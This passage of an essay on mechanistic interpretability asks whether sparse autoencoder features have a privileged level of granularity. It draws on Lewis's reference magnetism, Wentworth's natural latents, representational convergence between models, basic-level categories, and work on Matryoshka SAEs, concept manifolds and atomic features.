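The best number of latents by description length also depends on the kind of text. If A and B coincided on 1% of tokens in news articles and 8% in scientific papers, description length would favour two latents for the news and three for the papers. The network's training text is a reasonable default, because it shaped the weights. But even in that text, how often two features coincide depends on what people write, whether or not the network has a separate part for the combination.

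The precision of the activation values can change which dictionary gives the shorter description. Suppose two SAEs have the same error. One has 16,384 latents, with 60 active on each token, and the other has 1,048,576, with 50 active. Identifying an active latent takes 14 bits in the smaller dictionary and 20 in the larger. With 7-bit activation values, the smaller dictionary needs 60 × 21 = 1,260 bits per token and the larger one needs 50 × 27 = 1,350. With 20-bit values, they need 2,040 and 2,000, so the larger dictionary gives the shorter description. Ayonrinde and colleagues restrict the choice of precision by lowering it until any further reduction would push the error past the tolerance.

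The choice of level also depends on the tolerance. If A and B coincide on 8% of tokens, we could use a single latent that is active only when both are present. This uses 0.40 bits, compared with 0.69 for three latents, but misses a feature on 4% of tokens. We would therefore choose the single latent over three only if the tolerance is loose enough to allow those misses.

Fel and colleagues base their error tolerance on how well the activations still work for downstream tasks. They rounded DINOv3's activations more and more coarsely and measured how well simple probes performed on them. Performance on image classification and segmentation (marking out the regions of an image) barely declined until about 20% of the variance was lost. Depth estimation needed about 90% of the variance to keep 95% of its accuracy. This is better than choosing an arbitrary tolerance, but the acceptable error still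 depends on the task.

Many dictionaries may therefore have nearly the same description length. On Lewis's account, a generalisation is a law only if all the best systems include it. We could be similarly cautious and attribute to the network only the units that appear in all the near-best dictionaries. A latent that splits differently from one dictionary to another would not qualify. This might leave very few units, but it would avoid treating a difference of 0.004 bits as a discovery about the network.

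### Measuring simplicity in a local language

In Williams's general scheme of parochial eligibility, simplicity is measured relative to a language L, and each choice of L yields its own measure of eligibility and therefore its own relation of reference. L can be the language of perfectly natural properties, or English. An SAE's coding scheme is another possible choice.

Besides the unfairness to French speakers' "vert", Williams identifies several problems with choosing English. English contains words such as "refers" and "true", so an account of reference based on it would use the notion it is supposed to explain. The account can also be uninformative. If "mass" is a basic word of English, all we learn about Newton's word is that it refers to mass. The results also depend on which year's English we use. "Spork" would name a reference magnet in the English of 2000 but not in the English of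 1900.

Williams suggests improving English before using it. We could remove words for reference and truth, add words for shades close to green, and replace confused terms with better ones. If physicists find rest mass the more useful quantity, the improved language will have a word for it, and Newton's "mass" will refer to rest mass after all. Similarly, researchers would revise a coding scheme when they learn more about networks, as Fel and colleagues did when they replaced directions with blocks.

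Some arbitrariness would remain, but Williams is willing to accept it. He draws on Hartry Field's view that choosing between two accounts of reference can be like choosing which side of the road to drive on. Either side works, so there is no deeper fact about which is correct. Some conventions are still worse than others, such as a rule that traffic must switch sides at midday.

This is easier to accept for words than for latents. Williams's rival reference relations can agree on the truth conditions of every sentence, and those are mainly what we need a theory of meaning for. But two coding schemes can differ on whether a dictionary should have two latents or three, which is what we wanted to find out. Field's view still suggests a useful test. If two dictionaries predicted equally well what happens when we alter the network, the choice between them could be merely conventional. We would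 have a reason to prefer one that predicted better, regardless of how many bits it took.

### The network's own vocabulary

If the network's own vocabulary consists of its representing parts, we have to answer the unit question before we can use that vocabulary, even if it seems less arbitrary than English or a code that researchers designed. If we took an SAE's latents as the vocabulary instead, every latent would have the shortest possible description, as Lewis's F did, and that dictionary would automatically score best. Starting with a provisional dictionary, using it to find a better one, and repeating until the answer stops changing wouldn't help either. Each dictionary is simplest in its own terms, so the process could stop wherever it started.

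Williams's remedy for circularity in English was to remove the words for semantic relations. Here, we could similarly describe features using only parts that we can identify without knowing what they represent, such as tokens, neurons and weights. This avoids the circularity but can favour the wrong units. In a language with a word for each neuron, a direction takes longer to describe the more neurons it involves. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things would then be one of the simplest units, while a latent for Arabic script could involve 500 neurons and be much more complicated.

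Using the network to measure error is safer. Ayonrinde and colleagues already allow the error tolerance to apply to the model's predictions, which requires no prior list of features. Errors that don't affect the output would then not count, so a dictionary would gain nothing by using latents for variation that the network ignores. But Braun and colleagues found that quite different dictionaries can preserve a model's predictions, and choosing the one with the shortest description would still require a coding language.

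## Whether natural abstractions pick out one level

The natural abstraction hypothesis is that the world makes some summaries useful to almost any learner. This offers a standard that wouldn't depend on choosing a coding language. If many different learners represented base64 text and none represented the digits in it, we would have a reason to prefer the broader feature.

John Wentworth, who proposed the hypothesis, divides it into three claims in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). Abstractability is the claim that, for most physical systems, a small summary contains all the information that matters far from the system. For instance, to predict how a gearbox behaves, we need the rotation angle of each gear but not the positions of its atoms. Convergence is the claim that many kinds of learner use roughly the same summaries. Human-compatibility is the claim that these summaries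 are the concepts people use in everyday thought.

Any of these could be true without the others. Learners might agree on summaries that people have no words for, or the world might allow several good summaries, and different learners might pick different ones. A commenter on Wentworth's post separates a "useful abstraction hypothesis" from a stronger "unique" one, and thinks the success of science supports only the weaker claim, since competing schools often describe the same phenomenon differently. We would need something like the stronger claim to select one level.

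Lang, Chan and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, split the claim about convergence into narrower claims. They take Wentworth to claim that most learners draw from the same fairly small set of summaries, and that this set is roughly discrete. If it were not discrete, one learner could track a gear's speed plus a tenth of its temperature and another its speed plus a ninth of its temperature, with endless slightly different concepts in between.

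A discrete set of natural abstractions can still contain several levels. Lang and colleagues give the example of a computer, which we can describe by its electrons, by the voltages at points on its chips, or as an idealised logic circuit. Each description discards most of the detail in the one before it and still predicts well. Wentworth accepts this in the comments on his post, saying that people could have coarser or finer concepts of snow, each unambiguous. AISafety.info, a website that explains AI safety to beginners, adds in a footnote that one human concept might correspond to a few distinct natural abstractions. So the hypothesis doesn't imply a single level, even as its supporters state it.

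### Natural for prediction

The idea of natural abstractions resembles Lewis's view of reference. A commenter in one online discussion suspected that a good account of natural abstractions would involve reference magnetism, but expected that working out the exact relation would take a while.

Both ideas could explain how people learn words so quickly. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, point out that babies learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must have done nearly all the work of finding possible referents before they hear it. On this account, a child already has the concept of a dog when someone says "dog". Lewis's theory also shortens the list of candidates, but it doesn't require the child to have done anything in advance, because naturalness helps to determine which interpretation of the child is correct.

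The two notions can also disagree about particular properties. Wentworth counts the typical DNA sequence of a tree species as a natural abstraction, because one tree's sequence tells us a lot about other trees far away. If the Earth were destroyed and only one tree survived, he says, much of its sequence would no longer predict anything distant and would stop being a natural abstraction. On Lewis's measure, the sequence would be just as natural as before, because its definition in terms of physics would be just as long.

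This difference helps with artefacts, which are hard to define in terms of physics. Lang and colleagues think cars are probably natural abstractions, just as trees are. Base64 would qualify too, since millions of computers follow the same encoding. Naturalness in this sense depends on what else exists but not on who is interpreting it, and we can investigate it by experiment. It is closer to Dorr and Hawthorne's proposal about how often thinkers refer to a property than to Lewis's ranking.

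Some concepts depend on the thinker as well as the environment. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth gives a probability of about 10 to 20% to the view, which he attributes to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, that AI systems will use concepts fundamentally unlike ours. A less sweeping reply to the post, apparently by Yudkowsky, predicts some overlap for concepts that describe the environment, such as electrons, and much less for concepts such as "easy to understand", which depend on the mind doing the understanding. An SAE latent that mainly affects where the next layer attends may be a similar case. It concerns the network's own processing, so we should not expect the outside world to determine its level of granularity.

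### Mediation and redundancy

Wentworth and Lorell give the idea a mathematical form. Take two parts of the world that a learner can observe, X₁ and X₂, such as two well-separated chunks of a gas. In statistics, a latent is an unobserved variable that a model uses to explain its observations, and it need not have anything to do with an SAE. A latent Λ is a natural latent over X₁ and X₂ if it satisfies two conditions. The condition called mediation is that X₁ and X₂ are independent once we know Λ:

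P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

Redundancy is the condition that either part is enough to determine Λ:

H(Λ | X₁) = 0 and H(Λ | X₂) = 0

Here H(Λ | X₁) is the uncertainty about Λ, in bits, that remains after observing X₁. For a gas at equilibrium, temperature approximately satisfies both conditions. We can measure it from either chunk, and once we know it, we can learn almost nothing more about how molecules move in one chunk by observing the other.

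The conditions rarely hold exactly in real cases, so each has an error. The mediation error, ε_med, is the information, in bits, that X₁ and X₂ still share when we know Λ. The redundancy error, ε_red, is the larger of the two uncertainties about Λ that remain when we know only X₁ or only X₂.

Their main theorem concerns two latents that might belong to different learners. Suppose Λ satisfies mediation and Λ′ satisfies redundancy, over the same two parts. Then Λ determines Λ′, up to a small error:

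H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

This is because both parts contain the information in Λ′, so they share it, and everything they share has to go through Λ.

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the errors with a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails was more common, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two sets of flips. The majority result is nearly redundant, because both sets usually give the same one. They are likely to differ only when the bias is very close to one half, which leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. By the theorem, the bias determines Carol's majority result to within about 0.12 bits.

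This result applies to translation. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and each has a latent that satisfies mediation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice's latent is guaranteed to be recoverable from Bob's, whichever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural. A natural latent satisfies redundancy, so the theorem applies. Conversely, if the guarantee holds, it must hold when Bob uses X₁ itself as his latent, since X₁ trivially satisfies mediation. Alice's latent must then be recoverable from X₁ and, by the same argument, from X₂, so it satisfies redundancy.

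Two natural latents over the same parts must determine each other. So once we have chosen the parts, there is at most one natural latent, apart from different ways of coding the same information. Natural latents can therefore pick out a level only relative to a choice of parts.

### Coins from a factory

An invented example with nested levels shows why. A factory makes coins in batches, and all the coins in a batch have the same bias, landing heads either 30% or 70% of the time. There are two equally common types of factory. In a low factory, 80% of the batches have the 30% bias, so the average across batches is 38% heads. In a high factory, 80% have the 70% bias, so the average is 62%.

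Suppose we flip coins from one batch 200 times and split the flips into two parts, the first 100 and the last 100. Given the batch's bias, the two parts are independent, so the mediation error is zero. We can also infer the bias almost perfectly from either part, because 100 flips of a 30% coin hardly ever give 50 or more heads. The batch's bias is therefore a natural latent over the two parts.

The factory type is not a natural latent. Even if we knew the batch's bias, we would guess the factory type wrong one time in five, an uncertainty of 0.72 bits. Mediation fails by the same amount, because if we know only the factory type, we can still use the first 100 flips to predict the bias in the last 100.

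Now let the parts be two groups of 50 batches from the same factory, with 200 flips from every batch. Given the factory type, the groups are independent, and we can infer the type almost perfectly from either group. The factory type, or equivalently the factory average, is now the natural latent. The full list of 100 batch biases also satisfies mediation, but it is far from redundant. From one group, we can learn only the factory type about the other group's batches, so 50 × 0.72 = 36 bits of uncertainty about their biases remain.

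| Candidate | Parts: two halves of one batch | Parts: two groups of 50 batches |
|---|---|---|
| Batch bias (all 100 biases in the last column) | mediation error 0, redundancy error below 0.0001 | mediation error 0, redundancy error about 36 |
| Factory type | mediation error 0.72, redundancy error 0.72 | mediation error 0, redundancy error below 0.0001 |

Each level is natural relative to one choice of parts but not the other. The theory gives no reason to prefer halves of a batch to groups of batches as the parts. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the two learners can agree on some way to divide what they observe, and they usually picture parts separated in space or time, but both divisions fit that description.

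The theory does exclude bad summaries. One example is whether the first half of a batch contained an even number of heads. The second half gives almost no information about this, so the redundancy error is about one bit. A latent that combined the batch's bias with this fact would fail in the same way.

The natural latent condition allows some grue-like properties. Suppose the date of every batch is known, and call a batch "blow" if it has the 30% bias and comes from before 2050, or the 70% bias and comes from later. For anyone who knows the date, whether a batch is blow contains exactly the same information as its bias, so it is an equally good natural latent. Lewis's ranking was designed to separate such pairs of properties. The natural latent condition determines which information a summary contains, but not which of several equivalent properties the summary represents.

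One could try to find a privileged level without fixing the parts by asking how much information about distant things each additional dimension of the summary adds, as a reader of Wentworth's post suggests. If the gain dropped sharply after some number of dimensions, that number would be a good place to stop. But the same reader says there may be no sharp drop, and there wasn't one in the GPT-2 dictionaries that Leask and colleagues trained.

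Choosing the parts can also introduce the concepts that the theory is supposed to find. In the factory example, grouping flips by batch already assumes that batches matter. A commenter on *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, a forum post about the same theory, fears that the theory starts with the idea that dogs are things and works backwards. The commenter would rather start with the world, as thermodynamics started with observations about heat. If an algorithm instead searched thoroughly through all the ways of dividing up the flips, it would find both batches and factories.

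### Natural latents in base64 text

We can apply the two conditions to base64 by taking two distant stretches of one long base64 string as the parts. We can tell from either stretch that the string is base64. But we can't tell from the second stretch whether the fifth token of the first is a digit, so "digit in base64" fails redundancy.

But "base64 text" is too coarse to satisfy mediation, because some base64 strings encode ASCII text and others encode images or compressed files. If one stretch of a string shows signs of encoded text, the other probably will too, so the two stretches share information beyond the fact that they are base64. The latent must therefore also include the kind of data that the string encodes. Bricken and colleagues found that their base64 latent split into three, and this requirement matches the one for encoded ASCII better than the two for letters and digits.

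Adjacent tokens give a different result. A lone digit makes it less likely that the next token is a digit, so the latent "base64 text" doesn't make the two tokens independent. Adding "and the current token is a digit" to the latent would repair mediation, but redundancy would then fail because the next token doesn't reveal whether the current one is a digit. Wentworth and Lorell say that some sets of observations have no natural latent, even approximately, and adjacent base64 tokens may be an example. A network that predicts the next token still benefits from representing digits, so features can be useful to a network without being natural latents.

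The theorem's conditions may also fail in real networks. Two language models rarely make exactly the same predictions, and the variables inside them may not satisfy mediation. More importantly, the theorem shows only that someone could compute Alice's latent from Bob's. If Bob's latent is a complete copy of X₁, someone could compute Alice's latent from it, but Bob may have no separate part that represents Alice's latent. Wentworth and Lorell do expect learners to represent natural latents, because a system that has to pass its information through a narrow channel before making predictions can do so efficiently by sending the smallest variable that satisfies mediation. They offer this as an intuition, not a theorem, so experiments need to test whether learners converge.

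### Do different models converge?

Huh and colleagues (2024) claimed that natural abstractions do pick out one level, in what they call the Platonic representation hypothesis. As *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) summarises it, models develop increasingly similar representations as they grow larger and more capable, even when they differ in architecture, task and type of data. The proposed explanation is that images and text are both projections of one underlying reality, which better models approximate more closely.

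*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but finds no consensus on what the models are converging towards. Other 2026 work gives reasons to be more careful about the evidence itself.

One way to compare two models is to take an input, list the inputs that each model represents most similarly to it, and count how many the two lists share. Another is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs and equals 1 when the two models agree up to a change of scale. Both scores can be misleadingly high. Larger models have more layers, for example, which makes it more likely that some pair of layers will match by chance.

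Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for this by shuffling the data to remove any real correspondence and measuring the scores that arose by chance. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the increase in CKA with model size largely disappeared after the correction, but the increase in shared neighbours remained. As models grew, their representations became more similar in which inputs were close together, but not in how far apart the inputs were.

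This matters for the question of level because distances show where one group ends and another begins. For example, two models might each place four animals on a line.

| | Labrador | Poodle | Cat | Lion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Model 2 | 0 | 4 | 9 | 13 |

In both models, Labradors and poodles are each other's nearest neighbours, and so are cats and lions. But Model 1 has two obvious groups, one of dogs and one of cats, while in Model 2 the gap between the groups is hardly bigger than the gaps within them. So even if two models share every nearest neighbour, we could have different reasons for choosing a level in each.

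The correction itself is in dispute. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that Huh and colleagues claimed a very strong form of agreement from neighbour overlap, which is one of the weakest forms. But they also show that the growth of CKA can disappear because of how Gröger and colleagues treated a maximum over layers. They conclude that the question of convergence in the overall arrangement remains open.

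*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Untrained models had an average CKA of 0.864, higher than the 0.612 for trained models. The paper concludes that training makes models less alike, and that the remaining similarity comes from shared architectures and data. The similarity was concentrated in the layers before the model reaches an answer, and was strongest on hard problems where the models reasoned badly.

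The comparison with untrained models is a good reason not to assume that a high score means a model has learned anything. The conclusion about what remains is less secure, because untrained networks of similar design may treat inputs alike for reasons unrelated to meaning, and training could replace that similarity with a smaller amount that does reflect the world. We can't distinguish the two kinds of similarity from a single score. Even so, if models agree because they learned from much the same human writing, their agreement is evidence about that writing and only indirect evidence about anything beyond it.

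*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from convergence. It argues that the Platonic hypothesis has no criterion for what a representation is about, and so gives no way to tell a genuine representation of something from a spurious correlation. It suggests that a stronger version would need to look at how models use their representations in particular tasks. Agreement between networks doesn't answer the content question, since many networks could share the same stray activations.

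### Comparing features across models

Scores for whole layers give little information about individual features, so some researchers compare SAE latents directly. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) pairs latents that are active on the same tokens in different language models, then measures whether the paired latents are arranged similarly in the two models. It reports similar arrangements across a range of models. Bricken and colleagues found matching features in two small models, and this paper goes further by also testing the relations between features.

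Such comparisons may underestimate what models have in common if they use neurons instead of latents. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) shows that two models can represent the same features and still have neurons that match poorly. If each neuron in one model responds to a single feature and each neuron in the other mixes three features equally, the best-matching neurons have a correlation of 1/√3, or about 0.58.

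They tested this on toy models that had to store 64 features, each present 10% of the time, in 8, 16 or 32 neurons. They trained two models of each size from different starting values. Even for the features that both models represented, almost every neuron's best match in the other model had a correlation below 0.5. Comparing SAE latents instead of neurons sharply improved the match for the models with 16 and 32 neurons but worsened it for those with 8, perhaps because such small models had room for only a few features and represented different ones. Using SAE latents also improved the match between the deeper layers of image classifiers that differed only in their starting values.

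This is good evidence that networks can share features that we can't see by looking at neurons. But it doesn't help us find the right level, because Longon and colleagues gave each toy model's SAE exactly 64 latents, one for each feature. They could do this because they had made the data. Nobody can do the same for a language model, and sharing one dictionary among several models, the idea behind *SharedSAE* (2026), wouldn't change that.

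A better test would be to train SAEs with many dictionary sizes on many different networks, and check whether the features at one size recur across networks more reliably than those at the sizes above and below it. A peak would be evidence for a privileged level, although SAE training might account for some of it. If features recurred about equally well at every size, the networks would share both broad and narrow distinctions, and convergence would give no reason to prefer either.

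The evidence is mixed even on the simpler question of whether networks learn the same features. Lang and colleagues cite image classifiers, which often develop similar neurons and learn to classify examples in a similar order. They also cite separate training runs of the language model BERT, which generalised differently to new tasks, and networks trained on group theory problems, which learned different representations in different orders even with the same architecture and data order.

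### Why people say "dog"

People seem to prefer one level. Shown a picture of a labrador, most of us say "dog", not "animal" or "labrador". In the 1970s, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues called this the basic level. They found that people recognise a picture as a dog faster than as an animal or a particular breed, and that children usually learn basic-level words first. When Rosch asked people to list the properties of various categories, they listed few for furniture, many more for chairs, and hardly any extra ones for kitchen chairs.

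The list of properties suggests an explanation in terms of prediction. We can predict much more about an object if we know it is a chair than if we know only that it is furniture, but knowing it is a kitchen chair adds little. The psychologists Mark Gluck and James Corter formalized this idea in a measure called category utility, which is the number of additional properties we could guess correctly if we knew a thing's category, divided by the number of categories.

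Suppose a park contains equal numbers of labradors, poodles, robins and wrens. Six properties, such as having feathers, separate the dogs from the birds. Only the poodles have curly coats, and only the robins have red breasts. Someone who guesses each of these eight properties in proportion to how often it occurs will get 4.25 right on average. Knowing whether the animal is a dog or a bird raises this to 7.5, a gain of 3.25, or 1.63 for each of the two categories. Knowing the exact kind raises it to 8, a gain of 3.75, but only 0.94 for each of the four categories. "Animal" gives no gain, since everything in the example is an animal, so the middle level, dog or bird, has the largest gain per category.

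Now suppose that someone who breeds dogs and watches birds notices 20 properties that only the poodles have and 20 that only the robins have. The same calculation gives 4 for "dog" and "bird" and 4.5 for the four narrower categories, so the best level has changed even though the animals are the same.

Experiments on experts support this. James Tanaka and Marjorie Taylor found that dog experts often named dogs by breed, and recognised the breed as quickly as they recognised that the animal was a dog. Bird experts did the same with birds, but neither group did so outside its own field. Rosch had expected "oak" and "trout" to be basic, because anthropologists had found that people who live closer to nature usually name plants and animals at about that level. But her American participants treated "tree" and "fish" as basic.

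The preferred level therefore depends partly on the world and partly on the user. Feathers, beaks and wings go together in animals regardless of who is classifying them, and no amount of expertise would make "curly-coated or red-breasted" a good category. How finely to divide dogs depends on which differences someone has learned to notice, and on how much effort it takes to remember another category. Lang and colleagues mention basic-level categories only briefly, and warn that similarities between human minds are weak evidence about all minds. They think psychology may be more useful for finding concepts that people don't share.

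A commenter on Wentworth's post gives an example of that from navigation, in which traditional Polynesian sailors and Western anthropologists used different tools to find their way across the same ocean. When travelling between two islands, the sailors picture a third and follow its position against the stars. The anthropologists thought the third island was an emergency refuge, although it was sometimes imaginary. The sailors in turn had great difficulty understanding maps drawn from above.

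Which distinctions are useful to a language model depends on its training text and its loss. A model trained mainly on breeders' forums would often have to predict words that depend on the breed, so distinguishing labradors from poodles would improve its predictions. One trained mainly on children's stories might do nearly as well with "dog". If both models represented dogs, they would capture the same real division between animals, but one would subdivide dogs more finely than the other.

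## Whether the network has units of its own

If two models divide dogs differently, both divisions can be right, because each describes a different network. We could therefore look for parts that one particular network already has and use them to determine the level of granularity, rather than look for a level that suits every learner. An ordinary SAE is a poor guide to such parts because its latents change with the dictionary size. Researchers have proposed other candidates, including nested latents, curves, a special set of directions and, most recently, plain neurons.

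### Keeping several levels at once

A Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, tries to keep broad and narrow latents in the same dictionary. It arranges its latents in order. During training, a first group has to reconstruct the activation vector without help, then a larger group that includes the first, and finally the whole dictionary. With three nested groups, the reconstruction part of the loss is

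‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + ‖x − x̂₃‖²

where x̂₁ uses only the smallest group and x̂₃ uses every latent. On Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka SAEs show less absorption than standard ones, though they reconstruct the activations slightly less well.

Nesting can favor a latent for a general category over one for a specific category. Suppose a labrador produces the sum of a dog direction d and a labrador direction l, and a poodle produces the sum of d and a poodle direction p. The three directions are perpendicular and of length one, and half of all dogs are labradors and half are poodles. Suppose also that the smallest group has only one latent. If that latent fires only for labradors, it reconstructs them perfectly but misses poodles completely, so the average squared error is 1. If it fires for all dogs, its best direction is along 2d + l + p, which leaves a squared error of 0.5 on every dog.

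This preference for the broad latent depends on what the two breeds share. If two things had perpendicular directions and nothing in common, a latent for one of them would leave the same average error as a latent covering both. So the hierarchy that nesting produces partly reflects structure in the activations, rather than simply forcing unrelated things together.

But the broad latent points along d plus some of each breed's direction. This is hedging again, and the narrower latents have to correct for it, so the labrador latent ends up pointing along l − p, or "labrador rather than poodle". If the smallest group had room for two latents, it could have one for each breed and leave no error, so the loss wouldn't require a latent for dogs. The researcher's choice of group sizes therefore has a lot of influence over which levels appear.

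Tree SAEs build the hierarchy in more directly, by allowing a latent to activate only when its parent does. Every narrow latent then has a broader one above it, whatever the network does, so the tree is no evidence that the network has one. Finding the same levels with an SAE that has no built-in hierarchy would be more convincing. Dorrell's theorem rules this out for SAEs that penalise total activity, but the question is open for SAEs that limit the number of active latents instead.

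### Cutting up a curve

Both designs assume that a concept divides into a definite number of narrower ones. This suits dogs, which come in breeds, but temperature and colour vary continuously. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that language models represent many continuous concepts on manifolds, which are roughly smooth curves and surfaces.

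In layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, they found that the activations for days of the week form a loop, and those for colours lie on a curved surface along which hue and lightness vary. When they gradually moved activations from the centre of the "Wednesday" group to the centre of the "Thursday" group, the probabilities of the model's possible outputs changed smoothly, which is evidence that later layers respond to positions on the loop.

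A circle shows why this matters for dictionary size. Suppose a concept such as hue occupies a circle of radius one, and an SAE covers it with evenly spaced latents, only one of which is active at any point. The average squared error is about 0.087 with 6 latents, 0.023 with 12, and 0.006 with 24. Each doubling cuts the error to about a quarter, and the error keeps falling however many latents we add. We could also turn all the latents by the same angle without changing the average error. So the shape of the circle doesn't determine how many pieces to divide it into or where to put the boundaries between them.

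Bhalla and colleagues call this arrangement tiling. An SAE can also capture the manifold with a small fixed group of latents that work together. For the circle, four latents pointing up, down, left and right would rebuild every point exactly, with no more than two active at once. These four aren't unique either, because we could rotate them all together and they would work equally well. The circle and the plane the latents lie in would stay the same.

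To see which arrangement SAEs learn, the researchers made artificial data by summing points from several known manifolds in a 128-dimensional space. They trained SAEs with 512 latents and varied how many could be active. The SAEs captured the manifolds best when about four latents were active. With fewer active latents, unrelated manifolds had to share them. With more, many redundant latents were active at each point and individual latents became less specific, which the researchers call dilution. They report that SAEs trained on real models also tend to mix the two arrangements. This would explain some of the variation between training runs, since two runs can tile the same curve differently and do equally well.

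Bhalla and colleagues suggest treating the manifold as the unit and finding it by grouping latents that tend to be active together or to exclude one another. In the artificial data, these groups matched the original manifolds. They don't claim that real networks add up manifolds the way their model does.

For hue, this proposal mostly removes the question of level, because every shade is a position on one unit. Weekdays are less simple. Their activations form a loop, but ordinary text mentions only seven days, so dividing the loop into seven is better than dividing it into six or eight. Base64 text is hard to see as a curve with letters at one end and digits at the other. Most of the splits in this problem replace one category with a few distinct ones, and we still need to know which of these splits are the network's own.

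### Atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defend the older idea that there is a single correct list of directions. They start by assuming that every activation vector is an exact sum

f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M

in which x is an input, a₁ to a_M are the atomic directions, and at most K of the activation values z are above zero for any one input. They also assume that no combination of up to 2K directions comes close to cancelling out. This makes it possible to recover the activation values from the vector, even though there are far more directions than dimensions.

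From this they prove that the list is unique in a fairly strong sense. Every other dictionary that describes the vectors exactly must be worse in some respect. It needs at least K active features, and if it has fewer than M directions, it needs at least 2K for some inputs. Their informal example is a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and might save effort by coining the word "sidewalktree". But describing a tree without a sidewalk would then take two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk", instead of just "tree".

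The proof requires, roughly, that every set of K features occur together, with strengths that vary independently. The example of colours and shapes meets neither condition, because nothing in it is both red and green, and all blue squares are equally blue and equally square. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer the six original units to the nine combined ones. It does exclude "sidewalktree", but only because trees and sidewalks also occur separately.

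Peng and colleagues then prove that an SAE too small to hold all the atoms will still recover the most common ones, provided that the number of active latents is about right. An atom is guaranteed a latent if its frequency is at least some constant times the combined frequency of all atoms outside the m most common, where m is the dictionary size. If the frequency of the nth most common atom is proportional to 1/n², the number of guaranteed atoms grows as the square root of m, so a dictionary 32 times larger guarantees fewer than six times as many. In simulations, SAEs recovered many more atoms than the theorem guarantees.

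The theory predicts that many latents in a small SAE will reappear in all larger ones. To test this, the researchers used two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector, and trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 90 million texts. For each latent in the 4,096-latent SAE, they looked for a counterpart with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each of the five larger SAEs. About 73% of the latents for Google's embedding model had a counterpart in all five, as did 69% of those for Nvidia's.

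They also trained SAEs of the same size on different collections of text. Between 26% and 59% of the directions had a match in the other collection, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions in which data vary most.

A further prediction is that broad latents that disappear as the dictionary grows will return as it grows further. In the SAE with 512 latents, one latent was active on 96% of the inputs beginning with "ab" and on most others beginning with "a". With 2,048 latents, the nearest equivalent covered only 24% of the "ab" inputs, because "ab" had its own latent. In much larger dictionaries, a broad latent for "a" returned alongside the narrower ones.

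The dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs could have as many active latents as the largest. The number of active latents could plausibly explain much feature splitting, because an SAE that can use more latents per input has less reason to combine "a" and "ab" into one latent.

The largest dictionary for Google's model contained 114,762 parent-child pairs of latents, including those in a chain from food to potatoes to hash browns. The training did not require a hierarchy, so these pairs are better evidence that broad and narrow features coexist in the network than any tree SAE could give.

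The theory identifies these features by the inputs that activate them, not by their exact directions. If we reverse the shift that causes absorption, raising the dog feature's activation on labradors, the labrador direction changes but each feature is still active on the same inputs.

However, the persistence of directions is weak evidence that the network has units of its own, because latents that tile a circle would pass the same test even though a circle has no natural divisions. If six latents cover the circle in a small dictionary and twelve cover it in a larger one, every direction in the smaller set lies within 15 degrees of one in the larger, a cosine similarity of about 0.97. A test that compares activations is harder to pass by accident. If each latent is either on or off, a latent covering a sixth of the circle has a correlation of at most 0.67 with one covering a twelfth, and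 0.47 with one covering a twenty-fourth. Peng and colleagues' most impressive result is that 60% of the latents for Google's model and 66% of those for Nvidia's still persisted when they required a correlation of 0.7 in activations.

Even so, it doesn't show that splitting ever ends. The researchers think M is very large, and on their theory a dictionary with fewer than M latents will keep gaining finer ones as it grows. But if the theory is right, there may be no need to choose a level. "Base64 text" and "digit in base64" could both be atoms, and a dictionary with only one of them would be incomplete. However, the experiments used embeddings, while the question about base64 first came up in the middle layers of a model that predicts the next token.

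### Latents from untrained networks

All these results concern what an SAE finds in a set of vectors, and an untrained network also produces vectors. Common measures of SAE quality, such as reconstruction error and automated scores for how well the latents can be explained, are similar for trained language models and models with random weights. Some latents in trained models clearly come from learned computation, but an average score isn't enough to determine how many.

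One possible reason is that text itself consists of many features, few of which are present at a time, and that random layers largely preserve this structure. A model with random weights still gives each token its own vector, so an SAE could find a direction for the token "the". The resulting latent would be active only on "the" and would be easy to explain, even though the model has learned nothing about English.

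A good label is therefore very weak evidence that a latent is one of the network's own parts. But latents from trained networks aren't necessarily artefacts. Removing the Arabic-script latent, for example, harmed an ability that a random model doesn't have.

The same comparison would help test whether features are atomic. If 60% of latents also persisted across dictionary sizes for an untrained embedding model, persistence would reflect the texts rather than anything the model had learned. A much lower figure would make the atomic theory considerably more credible.

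### Back to neurons

Neurons don't raise this worry in the same form, because they are parts of the network whether or not anyone trains an SAE. In a language model's MLP layers, each neuron also applies a nonlinear function to its own input. Suppose two neurons with the ReLU function receive 3 and −1. They output 3 and 0. If we instead applied ReLU to the sum and difference of the inputs, 2 and 4, both would pass through unchanged, and converting back would give 3 and −1. Mixing the neurons before this step changes what the network computes, so the choice of neurons as units isn't arbitrary. There is no such reason to prefer one set of axes to another in the residual stream.

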